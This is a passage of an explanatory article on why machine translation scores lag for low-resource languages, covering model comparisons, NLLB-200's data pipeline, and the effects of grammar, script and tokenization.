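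GPT-5.2 also got higher grades than NLLB-200 in all 40 languages. On a scale of 1 to 5 for preserving the meaning, its lead was 3.4 points in Traditional Chinese, 2.3 in Wolof, 2.0 in Yoruba and 1.2 in Igbo. The large lead in Chinese suggests that NLLB-200's very low Chinese chrF++ scores reflect bad translation as well as the metric's bias. *ChatGPT MT* supports this with results from 2023, when ChatGPT scored 31.0 in Simplified Chinese and NLLB-200 scored 22.8 on the same reference translations.

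These results probably exaggerate the difference for ordinary text. The test consisted of questions and answers about fictional authors, full of names and dates, and Choenni and colleagues had already found that NLLB-200 tends to invent extra content when it translates names, dates and short phrases. The judge also came from the same company as the winning system. And as Skow and colleagues acknowledge, a lead of 2.3 points in Wolof doesn't show whether the Wolof is good.

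They therefore screened GPT-5.2's translations into more languages, using a learned metric and translation back into English. Fon, Dyula, Chokwe (a language of Angola and its neighbours) and Tosk Albanian did unusually badly on at least two of the checks. Since NLLB-200 did the back-translation, some of the failures may be its errors rather than GPT-5.2's. Fon and Dyula are also at the bottom of NLLB-200's per-language scores, so there is no sign that a stronger model has solved the problem for these languages.

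Open models have also kept improving. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared systems on 54 target languages and regional varieties using MetricX (lower is better). Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 averaged 3.3 when it reasoned before answering and 3.6 when it didn't, while the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 averaged 6.9. The original human translations, scored against their own revised versions, averaged 3.0. Nearly all of these languages have plenty of data. Some of the texts were whole paragraphs, in which NLLB-200 tends to skip sentences, so the comparison again favours the language models.

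The gap is now narrowing fastest for the languages where it was widest. *M-GATE* (August 2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports normalised translation scores on its harder items. The table shows scores for six of the ten languages in the benchmark's lowest tier, for two generations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 (high effort) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
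|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Tigrinya | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Dzongkha | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Guarani | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Fijian | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Quechua | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Maltese scores barely changed, while Fijian scores rose by 0.24 between the two Anthropic models and Tigrinya scores by 0.19 between the two OpenAI models. Quechua and Fijian still score more than 0.2 below Maltese. Newer models have since come out, so these gaps may already be smaller. But all ten languages in the table are in FLORES-200, so it doesn't include any of the languages that NLLB-200 left out.

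*DeepSEA* (October 2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, also reports MetricX scores for translation, where lower is better. The best models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 2.4 for high-resource languages and 3.5 for low-resource ones. Gemma 3, a free model, scored 2.9 and 6.1, so it is close to the best commercial models on high-resource languages but makes much worse errors on low-resource ones. People who can't pay for a commercial model, or can't send it their text for privacy reasons, therefore face a wider gap between languages than people who use the best models.

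*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on users' own devices, gives average chrF++ scores for translation into English from the 212 other languages of FLORES+. Muse Glimmer scores 53.7, Gemma 4 scores 54.9 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scores 53.2. In Meta's tests on FLORES+, NLLB-200 scored 54.2 and Gemma 3 scored 51.4. Different teams ran the two sets of tests, so a point or two could come from the set-up, but general-purpose models of moderate size now seem to translate these languages into English about as well as NLLB-200 does. These scores don't measure how well the newest models write the rarest languages, which remains an open question.

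Muse Glimmer's developers also used chrF++ to decide which languages the model supports. They tested the model on FLORES+, all 274 non-English varieties of BOUQuET and a third test set, and counted 137 varieties as supported, 88 of them as strong and 49 as usable. At least half of the tested varieties are therefore unsupported.

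## How the amount and quality of training data lower scores

The languages with the lowest scores are mostly the ones with the least parallel text. In the curve that Alastruey and colleagues used to set their resource levels, OMT's translation quality generally rises with the number of sentence pairs. This doesn't prove that a lack of data causes bad translation, because languages with millions of pairs usually also have standardized spelling and plenty of ordinary web text. Some languages with very little or very much data also don't fit the curve.

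To measure how much training data affects scores, researchers have to change the data and keep the rest of the system the same. Costa-jussà and colleagues did this for most steps in building NLLB-200, so we can follow a small language through their pipeline.

### Finding text in the right language

Meta began with 107.9 billion paragraphs from the web, 97.4% of them in high-resource languages. A language-identification program labelled each paragraph and then each of its sentences, and Meta dropped sentences whose label differed from their paragraph's. After further cleaning, 43.7 billion sentences remained, almost half of them in English. The median high-resource language had 234 million sentences and the median low-resource language had 4.4 million.

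Labelling errors do far more damage to languages with little text online. Suppose the web contains a billion English sentences and 100,000 in Fon, and the program labels 0.02% of the English ones as Fon. Even if it finds every real Fon sentence, the 200,000 mislabelled English sentences make up two-thirds of the text labelled Fon. The program's average false-positive rate on FLORES-200 was about 0.02%. The pairs it confused most were closely related languages, such as Dyula and Bambara, so it would rarely mistake English for Fon in edited text.

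Web pages are messier than the sentences in FLORES-200. The program's F1 score, which is 100 when it finds every sentence in a language and adds none from other languages, was 96 on FLORES-200 but 79 on web sentences that people had checked. Those web sentences were difficult cases in languages that an earlier version had handled badly, so the program's score on the web as a whole is probably higher than 79.

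The pipeline also accepted worse text in small languages. In high-resource languages, it kept a sentence only if the program's confidence in the label was at least 90%. The usual threshold was 50%, but the team lowered it to between 20% and 40% for languages where confidence rarely reached 50%. In English and a few other large languages, the team also scored sentences for quality with a language model and kept roughly the best 30%. Good language models for small languages are hard to train, so text in those languages skipped this check.

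Costa-jussà and colleagues cite a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues as a reason not to test their program on public web collections, where language labels are often unreliable.

### Matching sentences with their translations

The next step, called mining, searches the web text for sentences that happen to be translations of each other. An encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which should be similar for sentences with the same meaning in any language. For each sentence in a small language, a program then searches 21.5 billion English sentences for the one with the closest numbers.

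Some vague sentences are fairly similar to everything, so the program also divides the similarity of each candidate pair by the two sentences' average similarity to their four nearest neighbours in the other language. It keeps the pair if the result is at least 1.06. For example, a pair with a similarity of 0.80 and a neighbour average of 0.74 scores 1.08 and is kept, but if the average were 0.78, the pair would score 1.03 and be dropped.

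Meta trained new encoders for 148 languages, often grouping a small language with a larger relative, and mined 761 million sentence pairs with English. The table compares Standard Malay with Papiamento (a Creole of Aruba and Curaçao), Kabuverdianu (the Creole of Cape Verde) and Tamasheq (a Berber language of the Sahara, here in Latin script). The BLEU scores are for separate small models that Meta trained to translate each language into English.

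| | Malay | Papiamento | Kabuverdianu | Tamasheq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sentence pairs | 2.3 million | 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,200 |
| Web sentences in the language | 640 million | 28 million | 227,000 | 23,000 |
| Encoder's matching errors on FLORES-200 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 24.1% |
| Mined pairs | 40.5 million | 7.3 million | 656,000 | 240,000 |
| BLEU with existing pairs | 34.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
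| BLEU with mined pairs added | 41.4 | 40.9 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

Papiamento and Kabuverdianu both started with almost no parallel text, and the encoder worked well for both. Papiamento had over 100 times as much web text as Kabuverdianu, and it ended up level with Malay. Kabuverdianu has almost three times as many mined pairs (656,000) as web sentences, so the program must have matched many of its sentences with several English ones. These pairs are unlikely to all be good translations.

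The encoder mismatched about one in four test sentences for Tamasheq. Tamasheq in the Tifinagh script had only 5,000 web sentences and an error rate of 36%, and Meta mined no data for it.

A large number of mined pairs doesn't guarantee a good system. Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria, had 3.1 million and reached a BLEU of only 6.2, while Māori reached 20.5 with 3.2 million. Kabyle looks like a data-rich exception to the curve. Its encoder had an error rate of only 1% on clean test sentences, so noisy web text or the language's grammar are likelier causes of its low score. For Fijian, adding 2.2 million mined pairs didn't improve BLEU, which was 15.0 before and 14.6 after.

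Some of the mined text is probably machine translation, because many websites translate their pages automatically. A system trained on such pages learns to copy another system's mistakes. Costa-jussà and colleagues noted that commercial services didn't cover most of the small languages they studied in 2022, which limited the problem. Translation services now cover more languages, so newer collections probably contain more machine-translated text.

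### Filtering

Before training, Meta removed sentence pairs with very different lengths, pairs in the wrong language, duplicates, and pairs with offensive words on one side only. To test the filters, the team trained models for single language pairs with and without them.

| English into | Pairs before | Pairs after | chrF++ before | chrF++ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samoan | 7.3 million | 3.8 million | 48.7 | 49.4 |
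| Southern Sotho | 10.2 million | 6.2 million | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Akuapem Twi | 7.1 million | 2.9 million | 35.7 | 36.7 |
| Venetian | 8.1 million | 3.8 million | 37.7 | 40.6 |
| Umbundu | 1.2 million | 0.8 million | 13.1 | 23.3 |

Removing between a third and three-fifths of the pairs never lowered the score. Umbundu's ten-point jump is an outlier and may be partly luck, but the rest of the table shows that much of the raw data was useless. A language's position on the data curve therefore also depends on whether its sentence pairs are counted before or after filtering. Akuapem Twi had 7.1 million pairs before filtering and 2.9 million after.

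### Back-translation

Back-translation makes new sentence pairs out of text in one language. To train a system to translate from English into Wolof, developers take real Wolof sentences from the web and have an existing model translate them into English. The new model then learns to produce the real Wolof sentence from the machine-made English one. Translation errors are therefore mostly in the input, and the model learns to write from genuine Wolof. The method needs text in the target language and a model that can already translate from it, and the languages with the lowest scores often lack both.

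Meta trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on more and more kinds of data and tested it on FLORES-200. The table shows the chrF++ scores. "Very low" here means fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs, while Alastruey and colleagues use a limit of 40,000.

| Training data | High, out of English | Very low, out of English | High, into English | Very low, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pairs | 52.8 | 28.1 | 60.5 | 36.7 |
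| + mined pairs | 55.2 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 46.1 |
| + back-translation by a neural model | 55.1 | 34.0 | 64.8 | 50.8 |
| + back-translation by older statistical systems | 55.5 | 34.0 | 64.9 | 50.9 |

Gains of this size matter to readers. When Meta had people rate translations from different versions of its models, the raters almost always noticed an improvement of one chrF++ point.

The extra data cut the gap between the high and very low groups from 23.8 points to 14.0 for translation into English, but only from 24.7 to 21.5 for translation out of English, where back-translation added nothing for the very low group. Meta got similar results when it repeated the test with a larger model and all 202 languages. Languages in the very low group gained 18.6 points into English and 6.6 out of it.

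Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the abundance of clean English text, which improves both the mined and the back-translated pairs. Text in the small language is much scarcer, and neither mining nor back-translation creates more of it. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the team hid parts of sentences in each language and trained the model to restore them. This raised scores for the very low group by 1.1 points for translation out of English and 1.9 for translation into it. The benefit became negligible once the training data included back-translation, because all these methods use the same web sentences.

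### Training one model on many languages

The final training set had more than 18 billion sentence pairs in 2,440 directions, but most language pairs had fewer than a million. To measure what small languages gain from sharing a model, Meta trained separate models for 11 languages on the same data. On average, the shared model scored 9.6 chrF++ points higher when translating into English and 5.1 points higher when translating from English.

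The shared model's gains over separate models were very uneven for translation out of English. Nepali rose from 32.4 to 48.6, while Pashto fell from 37.1 to 36.5 and Gujarati from 51.7 to 51.4. Asante Twi gained the most, from 16.8 to 36.2. It is so close to Akuapem Twi that some sentences are identical in both, and Akuapem already scored 36.7 with its own model. The shared model could therefore use Akuapem data for Asante, which is probably how some languages with almost no data score far above the curve. Gains into English may depend less on related languages, since the shared model was trained on far more English than any of the separate ones.

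A model large enough to be shared by 200 languages can memorize the few thousand training sentences available for a low-resource language. It then gets worse at translating new sentences in that language while still improving in French. In one test, Meta replaced an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model with a much larger one that activates only part of its network at a time and uses the same amount of computation per step. For translation out of English, scores rose from 55.4 to 55.9 for high-resource languages but fell from 31.6 to 29.7 for very low-resource ones.

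Meta reduced memorization of the training data by randomly switching off parts of the network during training and by introducing the languages whose data was most easily memorized late. In the full system, the late start raised scores for very low-resource languages from 52.5 to 55.6 into English, and from 39.0 to 39.5 out of it. So a small part of the gap came from training schedules that suit languages with a lot of data, and developers can fix this without collecting new data.

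### When most of the text is the Bible

A Bible translation, with about 31,000 verses, is often the largest parallel text that a small language has, and Meta's mined data also contained Bible text. Models trained mostly on scripture have few everyday words in their training data.

NLLB-200 doesn't cover Limbum, a language of north-western Cameroon. Ntohsi, Tuyishimire and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT*, collected 8,837 Limbum–English pairs. About 7,400 are New Testament verses paired with an English Bible from 1901, and the rest are dictionary entries. They trained models on 7,070 pairs and tested translation into English on 885 others.

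| System | All test pairs | Bible verses | Dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, no Limbum training | 12.5 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| New model trained only on the Limbum pairs | 14.5 | 15.6 | 6.4 |
| NLLB-200 after training on the Limbum pairs | 47.3 | 48.7 | 24.4 |

NLLB-200 alone and the Limbum data alone both gave scores typical of worthless output. Only fine-tuning NLLB-200 (training it further) on the Limbum data worked. With more Limbum data, the score of one version of the fine-tuned model rose from 20.4 with 707 pairs to 32.1 with 1,768 and 46.7 with all 7,070.

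But the 47.3 largely measures translation of the New Testament, since 739 of the 885 test pairs are verses. The first three gospels also tell many of the same stories in similar words, so some test verses probably have close copies in the training data. Scores for everyday words were much lower, which a test made up only of Bible verses would not have shown. When the team left the 1,166 dictionary pairs out of training, the score on dictionary entries fell from 25.5 to 15.3, while the overall score dropped by only 1.1 points.

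It is also unclear what NLLB-200 contributed. Ntohsi and colleagues labeled the Limbum input first as Swahili and then with a new label that averaged those for Swahili, Luganda and Lingala, and the scores were nearly the same (47.3 and 46.7). None of the three languages is a close relative of Limbum. Much of the 33-point advantage over the new model could come from NLLB-200's earlier training on English, which the new model had to learn from 7,070 sentences. Since the team didn't test translation into Limbum, we don't know whether a model could learn to write it from the same data.

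### Adding small amounts of clean data

A small set of professional translations can train better models than a larger set of publicly available ones, which suggests that poor data is part of the problem. For NLLB-Seed, professionals translated about 6,000 Wikipedia sentences into 39 languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues tested this data on translation into and out of English for Balinese, Dinka, Fulfulde and Māori. Models trained on 10,000 to 31,000 publicly available sentence pairs averaged a chrF++ of 14.5, while models trained on the 6,200 seed pairs averaged 17.4. Models trained on both averaged 20.5.

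The team then replaced 6,200 of the public pairs with seed pairs, keeping the total the same. The average score rose from 14.4 to 20.0. With back-translation, the average was 16.3 without the seed pairs and 22.7 with them. (These are averages of the eight results. The averages printed in the paper are higher and don't match its own rows.) For English to Māori, the swap and back-translation together raised the score from 23.0 to 36.2.

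Better translations are one possible reason that training on the seed data gave higher scores than training on scripture. Another is that the seed sentences are more like the test, FLORES-200, because both come from Wikimedia sites. Many of the scores are also so low that the output was probably useless with either kind of training data.

Word lists can also raise scores. For *GATITOS*, Jones, Caswell and colleagues (2023) had about 4,000 English entries, 93% of them single words, translated into 170 languages. They tested the lists on 24 languages using a Google model trained on web text in about 200 languages. For languages with no parallel text, the average chrF for translation out of English was 26.6. Adding word pairs from GATITOS and a larger public dictionary raised it by 5.1 points. The best method, which included swapping words in ordinary sentences for their dictionary translations,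 raised it by 7.0 points. The same method raised the average for translation into English by only 2.9 points.

Jones and colleagues also found that the quality of word lists mattered more than their size. In larger models, small, carefully made lists like GATITOS improved chrF about five times as much as Panlex, a noisier dictionary from which the team took 66 million word pairs.

Meta used the same approach for OMT, continuing to train Llama 3 on a large multilingual collection plus mined pairs, back-translations and a new set called MeDLEy. Linguists wrote MeDLEy in several languages, and translators extended it to 108 languages that have extremely little data. Other public sets, such as SMOL, also provide human translations for small languages. But Alastruey and colleagues warn that the available collections contain too much formal and religious text and too little dialect and everyday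 speech, so making them bigger doesn't reliably improve coverage.

### Costs, and the languages left out

Mining takes a lot of computing. Meta processed 37.7 petabytes of data on many machines over several months. A seed set needs far less computing but a lot of human work, since translating 6,000 sentences into 39 languages means producing more than 230,000 sentences. Fine-tuning takes the fewest resources of the three, and Ntohsi and colleagues did it on a single rented graphics processor. They could do so only because other people had already translated the New Testament into Limbum and compiled a dictionary.

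Fine-tuning also seems to help most when a model translates into a language it already writes well. Meta fine-tuned NLLB-200 on 2,000 chat messages for each of six languages, five of them low-resource. With the standard training method, scores rose by 8.9 points for translation into English or Russian but by only 2.0 points for translation into the low-resource languages. A modified method raised the gain for the low-resource languages to 3.7 points.

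OMT-LLaMA can also use existing translations without further training. When it translates a sentence, it can retrieve similar sentences and their translations to use as examples. This requires a collection of translations to search. A model also can't learn a language from a few examples, as ChatGPT's meaningless Santali showed.

All these methods need written text, and some varieties have almost none. Two of the 204 entries in FLORES-200, Arabic in Latin letters and Minangkabau in Arabic script, had no training data, so Meta left them out of NLLB-200. Meta also excluded many languages that are mainly spoken or have no written standard. Even OMT covers less than a quarter of the world's languages. A rarely written language may have no reference translations, so chrF++ can't measure how far behind it is.

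## How grammar, script, tokenization and decoding affect scores

Even with equal amounts of training data, some languages would probably score lower because of their grammar, their script, or the way models split and generate text. The effect of these factors is hard to measure because languages that differ a lot from English also tend to have little data.

One approach is to give two languages equal amounts of data. In *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*, Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025) fine-tuned the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 on two related Indigenous languages of Brazil, Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu. The table shows average chrF scores for translation to and from Portuguese.

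| Training pairs | Guarani Mbya to Portuguese | Nheengatu to Portuguese | Portuguese to Guarani Mbya | Portuguese to Nheengatu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| 500 | not tested | 41.4 | not tested | 48.2 |
| 3,319 | 40.2 | 60.0 | 43.4 | 62.5 |
| 6,699 | none available | 66.9 | none available | 69.1 |

With equal data, Nheengatu scored about 20 points higher than Guarani Mbya in both directions, and a larger version of NLLB-200 didn't close the gap. The researchers suspect grammar is the reason, because Guarani Mbya has more complicated word forms and switches between two sentence orders, while Nheengatu became simpler during centuries as a common language of the Amazon.

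However, the training texts and test sentences were different for each language. The Nheengatu test sentences were shorter (an average of 4.6 words, compared with 6.5), and many of the translations were nearly perfect, which may mean that the test closely resembled the training text. Nheengatu also has many Portuguese loanwords, which could make it easier to translate regardless of its grammar. The experiment rules out the number of sentence pairs as the explanation for the gap, but it can't establish that grammar is the cause.

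### A regression on 364 language pairs

*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) examines the effect of grammar across many more languages. The researchers translated the 997 development sentences of FLORES+ from seven source languages (English, Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese) into 52 target languages, for 364 language pairs. They used the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 and the 9-billion-parameter Tower+, and scored the translations with chrF++ because learned metrics are unreliable for low-resource languages.

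They then ran a regression, which estimates how much the score changes with one factor when the others stay the same. Turkish has a different word order from Spanish and also less text on the web, so comparing these two languages can't show which difference matters. Across many languages, word order and the amount of web text don't always vary together, so a regression can estimate their effects separately.

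One factor was how head-final the target language is, meaning how often the main word of a phrase comes last. Japanese is strongly head-final, with the verb at the end of the sentence and the equivalent of "to" after "Tokyo". Another factor was how varied the words in a text are, which roughly indicates how many forms each word takes. The table gives the change in chrF++ for each factor. For factors that vary by degree, this is the change for an increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average).

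| Factor | NLLB-200 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tower+ officially supports the target language | not included | +15.2 |
| Source and target share a script | +5.7 | +10.4 |
| More web text in the target language | +3.3 | +6.3 |
| Source and target are more distantly related | −1.2 | no clear effect |
| Target text has more varied words | no clear effect | −2.0 |
| Target language is more head-final | −2.6 | −3.1 |

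For NLLB-200, the source language alone explained 7% of the variation in scores. Adding the amount of web text raised this to 20%, and adding shared script raised it to 33%. The last three factors brought it to 40%, and head-final order accounted for four of those seven percentage points. Grammar therefore has a measurable effect, but it is small compared with the 47-point gap between French and Fon. The remaining 60% of the variation is unexplained.

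With the other factors equal, translations from the other six source languages scored 3.7 to 10.3 points lower than translations from English. Part of this gap could come from the test, because the human translators also worked from English and their reference translations follow its wording.

The 5.7 points for a shared script partly reflect a real advantage, since a system can copy names and reuse word pieces common to both languages. But five of the seven source languages use the Latin alphabet, so "shared script" mostly means that the target language uses it too, and chrF++ favours such languages over Chinese or Amharic. The effect of word order may be inflated in the same way. Japanese and Korean are strongly head-final, and chrF++ underrates both because of how they are written.

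Experiments that change only the grammar avoid this problem. Hirak and colleagues describe one in which researchers created artificial versions of English. With little training data, the versions with flexible word order and case endings were harder for translation systems to learn than those with fixed order and no endings. This is probably the best evidence that grammar itself matters, although an altered English is much simpler than a real language.

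### What official support is worth

Tower+ is a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained specifically to translate 22 languages. Whether it supports the target language affected its scores more than any other factor and explained nearly half of their variation. It scored higher than NLLB-200 in most of the target languages it supports and lower in all the others.

That training accounts for only part of the 15.2 points, because developers tend to choose languages with a lot of good data, and the estimate of web text corrects for this only roughly. Still, developers can choose to support another language, unlike its word order, which is fixed.

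Translation models can produce text in the wrong language when they haven't been trained to translate the target language. *How Multilingual Are Large Language Models Fine-Tuned for Translation?* (Richburg and Carpuat, 2024) tested earlier Tower models on all 132 directions between 12 languages, six of which Tower had been trained to translate. When the target was Icelandic, which was not one of the six, only about 40% of the output was in Icelandic. NLLB-200 wrote in the right language at least 97% of the time.

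Tower was trained on Korean, and when translating into Korean it wrote in the right language more than 90% of the time. But the best Tower model still did worse than the smallest NLLB-200 model when translating into Korean from each of the 11 other languages. It did better than that model when translating from Korean into nine of the 11. Richburg and Carpuat suggest two possible causes. Korean grammar is unlike that of most of the other languages in Tower's training, and Tower's vocabulary splits Korean text into more than three times as many pieces as English.

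### Predicting scores without reading the translations

In *No Text Needed*, Lundin, Adelani and colleagues (2025) predicted the chrF scores of translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o in about 200 languages without comparing the translations with a reference. They used each language's region, family, script and Joshi class (a ranking by available resources), along with token counts and the average number of tokens per word. The best method, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, explained 72% of the variation in scores for translation out of English and 66% for translation into English. Its predictions were off by about eight or nine points on average.

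European languages scored between 55 and 65, and African languages between 35 and 45. Indo-European languages scored 15 to 20 points higher than Niger-Congo and Austronesian ones.

These results show that the inequality is systematic, but not that region causes it. Region predicts translation scores largely because languages in the same region tend to have similar amounts of parallel text. African languages have far less of it on average than European ones, and several African languages with more, such as Swahili, score well. In Meta's experiments, adding data also raised the scores of the languages that had the least.

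The five highest-scoring scripts were Armenian, Hebrew, Thai, Greek and Cyrillic, with Latin sixth. This ranking probably reflects which languages use each script more than how easy the script itself is to translate. Armenian, Greek and Thai are each the script of essentially one national language, while hundreds of languages use the Latin alphabet, including Fon, Wolof and many others with little data.

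The 72% is also less impressive than it sounds. The features included a code for each language, and some of the methods relied on it heavily, so the test data almost certainly contained the same languages as the training data. A program that only stored each language's average score would do well on such a test. The team warns against using such predictions to decide which languages get a translation service.

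### How a shared vocabulary splits words

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary that all languages share, typically with 100,000 to 250,000 entries. Most common English words are a single token, while a word in another language may take five or more.

Words in some languages are split into smaller pieces because of how developers build the vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. For example, "t" and "h" would merge early, and "th" and "e" soon after. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) used a typical web sample of one million sentences for 11 languages of Southeast Asia, in which 604,793 sentences were English and 236 were Lao. Lao combinations are too rare to be merged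 often, so Lao words stay in small pieces. Text in scripts other than Latin also starts in more pieces, because each character takes at least two bytes, while a plain Latin letter takes one.

*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) identifies another cause, unrelated to the amount of data. Many models inherited a rule from GPT-2 that splits text into words before any merging happens, and it defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, stores most vowels as marks attached to consonants, and the rule doesn't count these marks as letters. It therefore cuts a word at every vowel sign, and the merging step can't rejoin the pieces. The word "Nepali", written in Nepali, has six characters, three of them marks, and the rule cuts it into six pieces.

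To test this, the team built pairs of tokenizers that differed only in whether the rule counted marks as part of a word. Nepali took 4.78 tokens per word with the old rule and 1.58 with the corrected one, while English became 2% less efficient. When the team raised the share of Nepali in the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%, tokens per word changed by only 1.7% under the old rule and by 33.9% under the new one. Someone who blamed the high count under the old rule on a shortage of data would therefore waste effort collecting more text.

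The rule affected all 17 abugidas in the test, including Thai, Tamil and Burmese, and none of the languages written in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese script. GPT-4o's tokenizer doesn't have the problem, but among the most-downloaded text-generation models whose tokenizers the team could classify, 63% have it. Many of those models are used only for English, which limits the harm.

| Tokenizer | Nepali tokens per word | English tokens per word |
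|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.97 | 1.28 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.98 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.57 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 2.32 | 1.23 |
| NLLB-200 | 1.92 | 1.40 |

NLLB-200 does well because Meta balanced the languages when it built the vocabulary. However, its tokenizer deletes some characters, such as curly quotation marks and the invisible joiners that some scripts need. The deleted characters make up 0.2% of the Nepali text.

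### Cost, length limits and errors

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) explains that when a language's text splits into more tokens, its speakers pay more for the same request, wait longer for the answer and fit less text into the model's context window (the amount it can process at once). Users can't avoid this, because the model's vocabulary is fixed.

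Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many GPT-4o tokens as English for the same content. At that ratio, a context window of 128,000 tokens holds as much content in Bengali as 82,000 tokens hold in English. The ratio for Bengali is 4.5 with the Qwen2.5 and Mistral tokenizers. Yoruba had the highest ratio on GPT-4o, 2.37, although it uses the Latin alphabet. Its tone marks and dotted letters are a likely reason.

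Limits on output length can also cut off translations in languages that need many tokens per sentence. A 20-word Nepali sentence takes about 131 tokens with the Qwen2.5 tokenizer and 46 with GPT-4o's. With the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, the 128-token limit that Richburg and Carpuat used for their 12 languages would cut off the end of this sentence and lower its chrF++ score.

In theory, more tokens also mean more chances to make a mistake. A model that picked the right token 99% of the time would get a 25-token English sentence entirely right 78% of the time, but a 131-token Nepali sentence only 27% of the time. The real effect is smaller, because the last pieces of a word are usually easy to guess from the first ones.

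Training costs rise too, though probably less than some estimates suggest. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a language with twice as many tokens costs four times as much to train on, because the computation for a passage grows with the square of its length. But developers usually train on chunks of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many chunks and about twice the cost. The Southeast Asian experiment supports this estimate. One tokenizer produced 3.7 times as many tokens as another from the same text, and training took 4.4 times as long, not the 14 times that squaring would predict.

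### Do more tokens per word mean worse translation?

Studies disagree about whether tokenization affects translation scores. In *No Text Needed*, tokens per word helped predict GPT-4o's scores, especially for translation out of English. Hirak and colleagues found no significant effect of the same measure in their regressions for NLLB-200 and Tower+ after controlling for the other factors.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The most accurate method in *No Text Needed* gave tokens per word less than 5% of the weight for translation out of English. Only the second-best method gave it a large weight (about 20%), and methods of that type tend to overrate features that take many different values. *No Text Needed* also calculated one of the two versions of the feature from GPT-4o's translations. If GPT-4o answered in English instead of Wolof, the number of tokens per word would drop, so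 the feature can reveal a failed translation.

The two studies also differ in their research questions. A language with little training data gets both short tokens and bad translations, so tokens per word can predict scores well without affecting them. Once a regression includes the amount of training data, tokens per word may explain little additional variation in scores. An effect is also harder to detect in NLLB-200 because its balanced vocabulary reduces the differences in tokenization between languages.

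*The Token Tax* also leaves cause and effect unclear. It compares tokens per word with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, for ten models and five subjects. More tokens per word went with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, but only 12 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The team didn't control for training data and says it can't separate the effect of training data from that of tokenization.

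Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measured how much of a model's vocabulary each language uses. They ran 3,000 sentences in each of 13 languages through the models' tokenizers and counted the distinct tokens. The Arabic sentences used 2,469 of the 151,669 entries in one Qwen3 model's vocabulary, or 1.6%. Across 22 language pairs, this share was clearly correlated with translation quality, measured with the learned metric COMET, in nearly all of the models. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew used the fewest tokens, and the pairs that included them had some of the lowest scores.

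But the measure is mainly a stand-in for training data, and the authors present it that way. In two models whose developers have published the mix of languages in the training data, languages ranked in a similar order by share of vocabulary used and by share of training data. The study therefore can't show whether a better vocabulary would help.

They also found that models that reason before answering write longer reasoning when they translate into languages with low vocabulary use. Longer reasoning was associated with better translations in two Qwen models but worse ones in DeepSeek-V3.2. Reasoning tokens also cost money, so speakers of these languages may pay more for both the translation and the reasoning, sometimes for no benefit.

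Lee and colleagues' experiment comes closest to settling the question because it changes the tokenizer while keeping the training text the same. They trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 million sentences, fine-tuned them for translation, and tested them on translation between English and ten other languages. Parity-aware BPE chooses merges that help the worst-off language. MYTE builds its codes from meaningful word parts such as stems and endings, and the Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes without a fixed vocabulary.

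| Tokenizer | Tokens relative to English | Training tokens (billions) | BLEU out of English | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 1.73 | 72 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 1.24 | 82 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 269 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Byte Latent Transformer | 2.87 | 42 | 10.8 | 11.7 |

Parity-aware BPE made token counts much more equal across languages but translated slightly worse than ordinary BPE. MYTE translated best, although it split text into by far the most tokens, so longer sequences are probably not the main cause of bad translation. Where the splits fall may matter more than how many there are. This would fit an earlier finding, cited by Hirak and colleagues, that complicated word forms made languages harder for models that read word pieces but not for one that read single characters.

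These BLEU scores are all low, and the models are tiny by current standards, so the ranking could change at a larger scale. For now, there is strong evidence that tokenizers make some languages more expensive, but only weak evidence that they make translations worse.

### Beam search

A model produces a translation one token at a time. Beam search extends several partial translations at once, so it can find a better sentence that starts with a less likely token. Greedy decoding would miss that sentence because it always takes the most probable next token.

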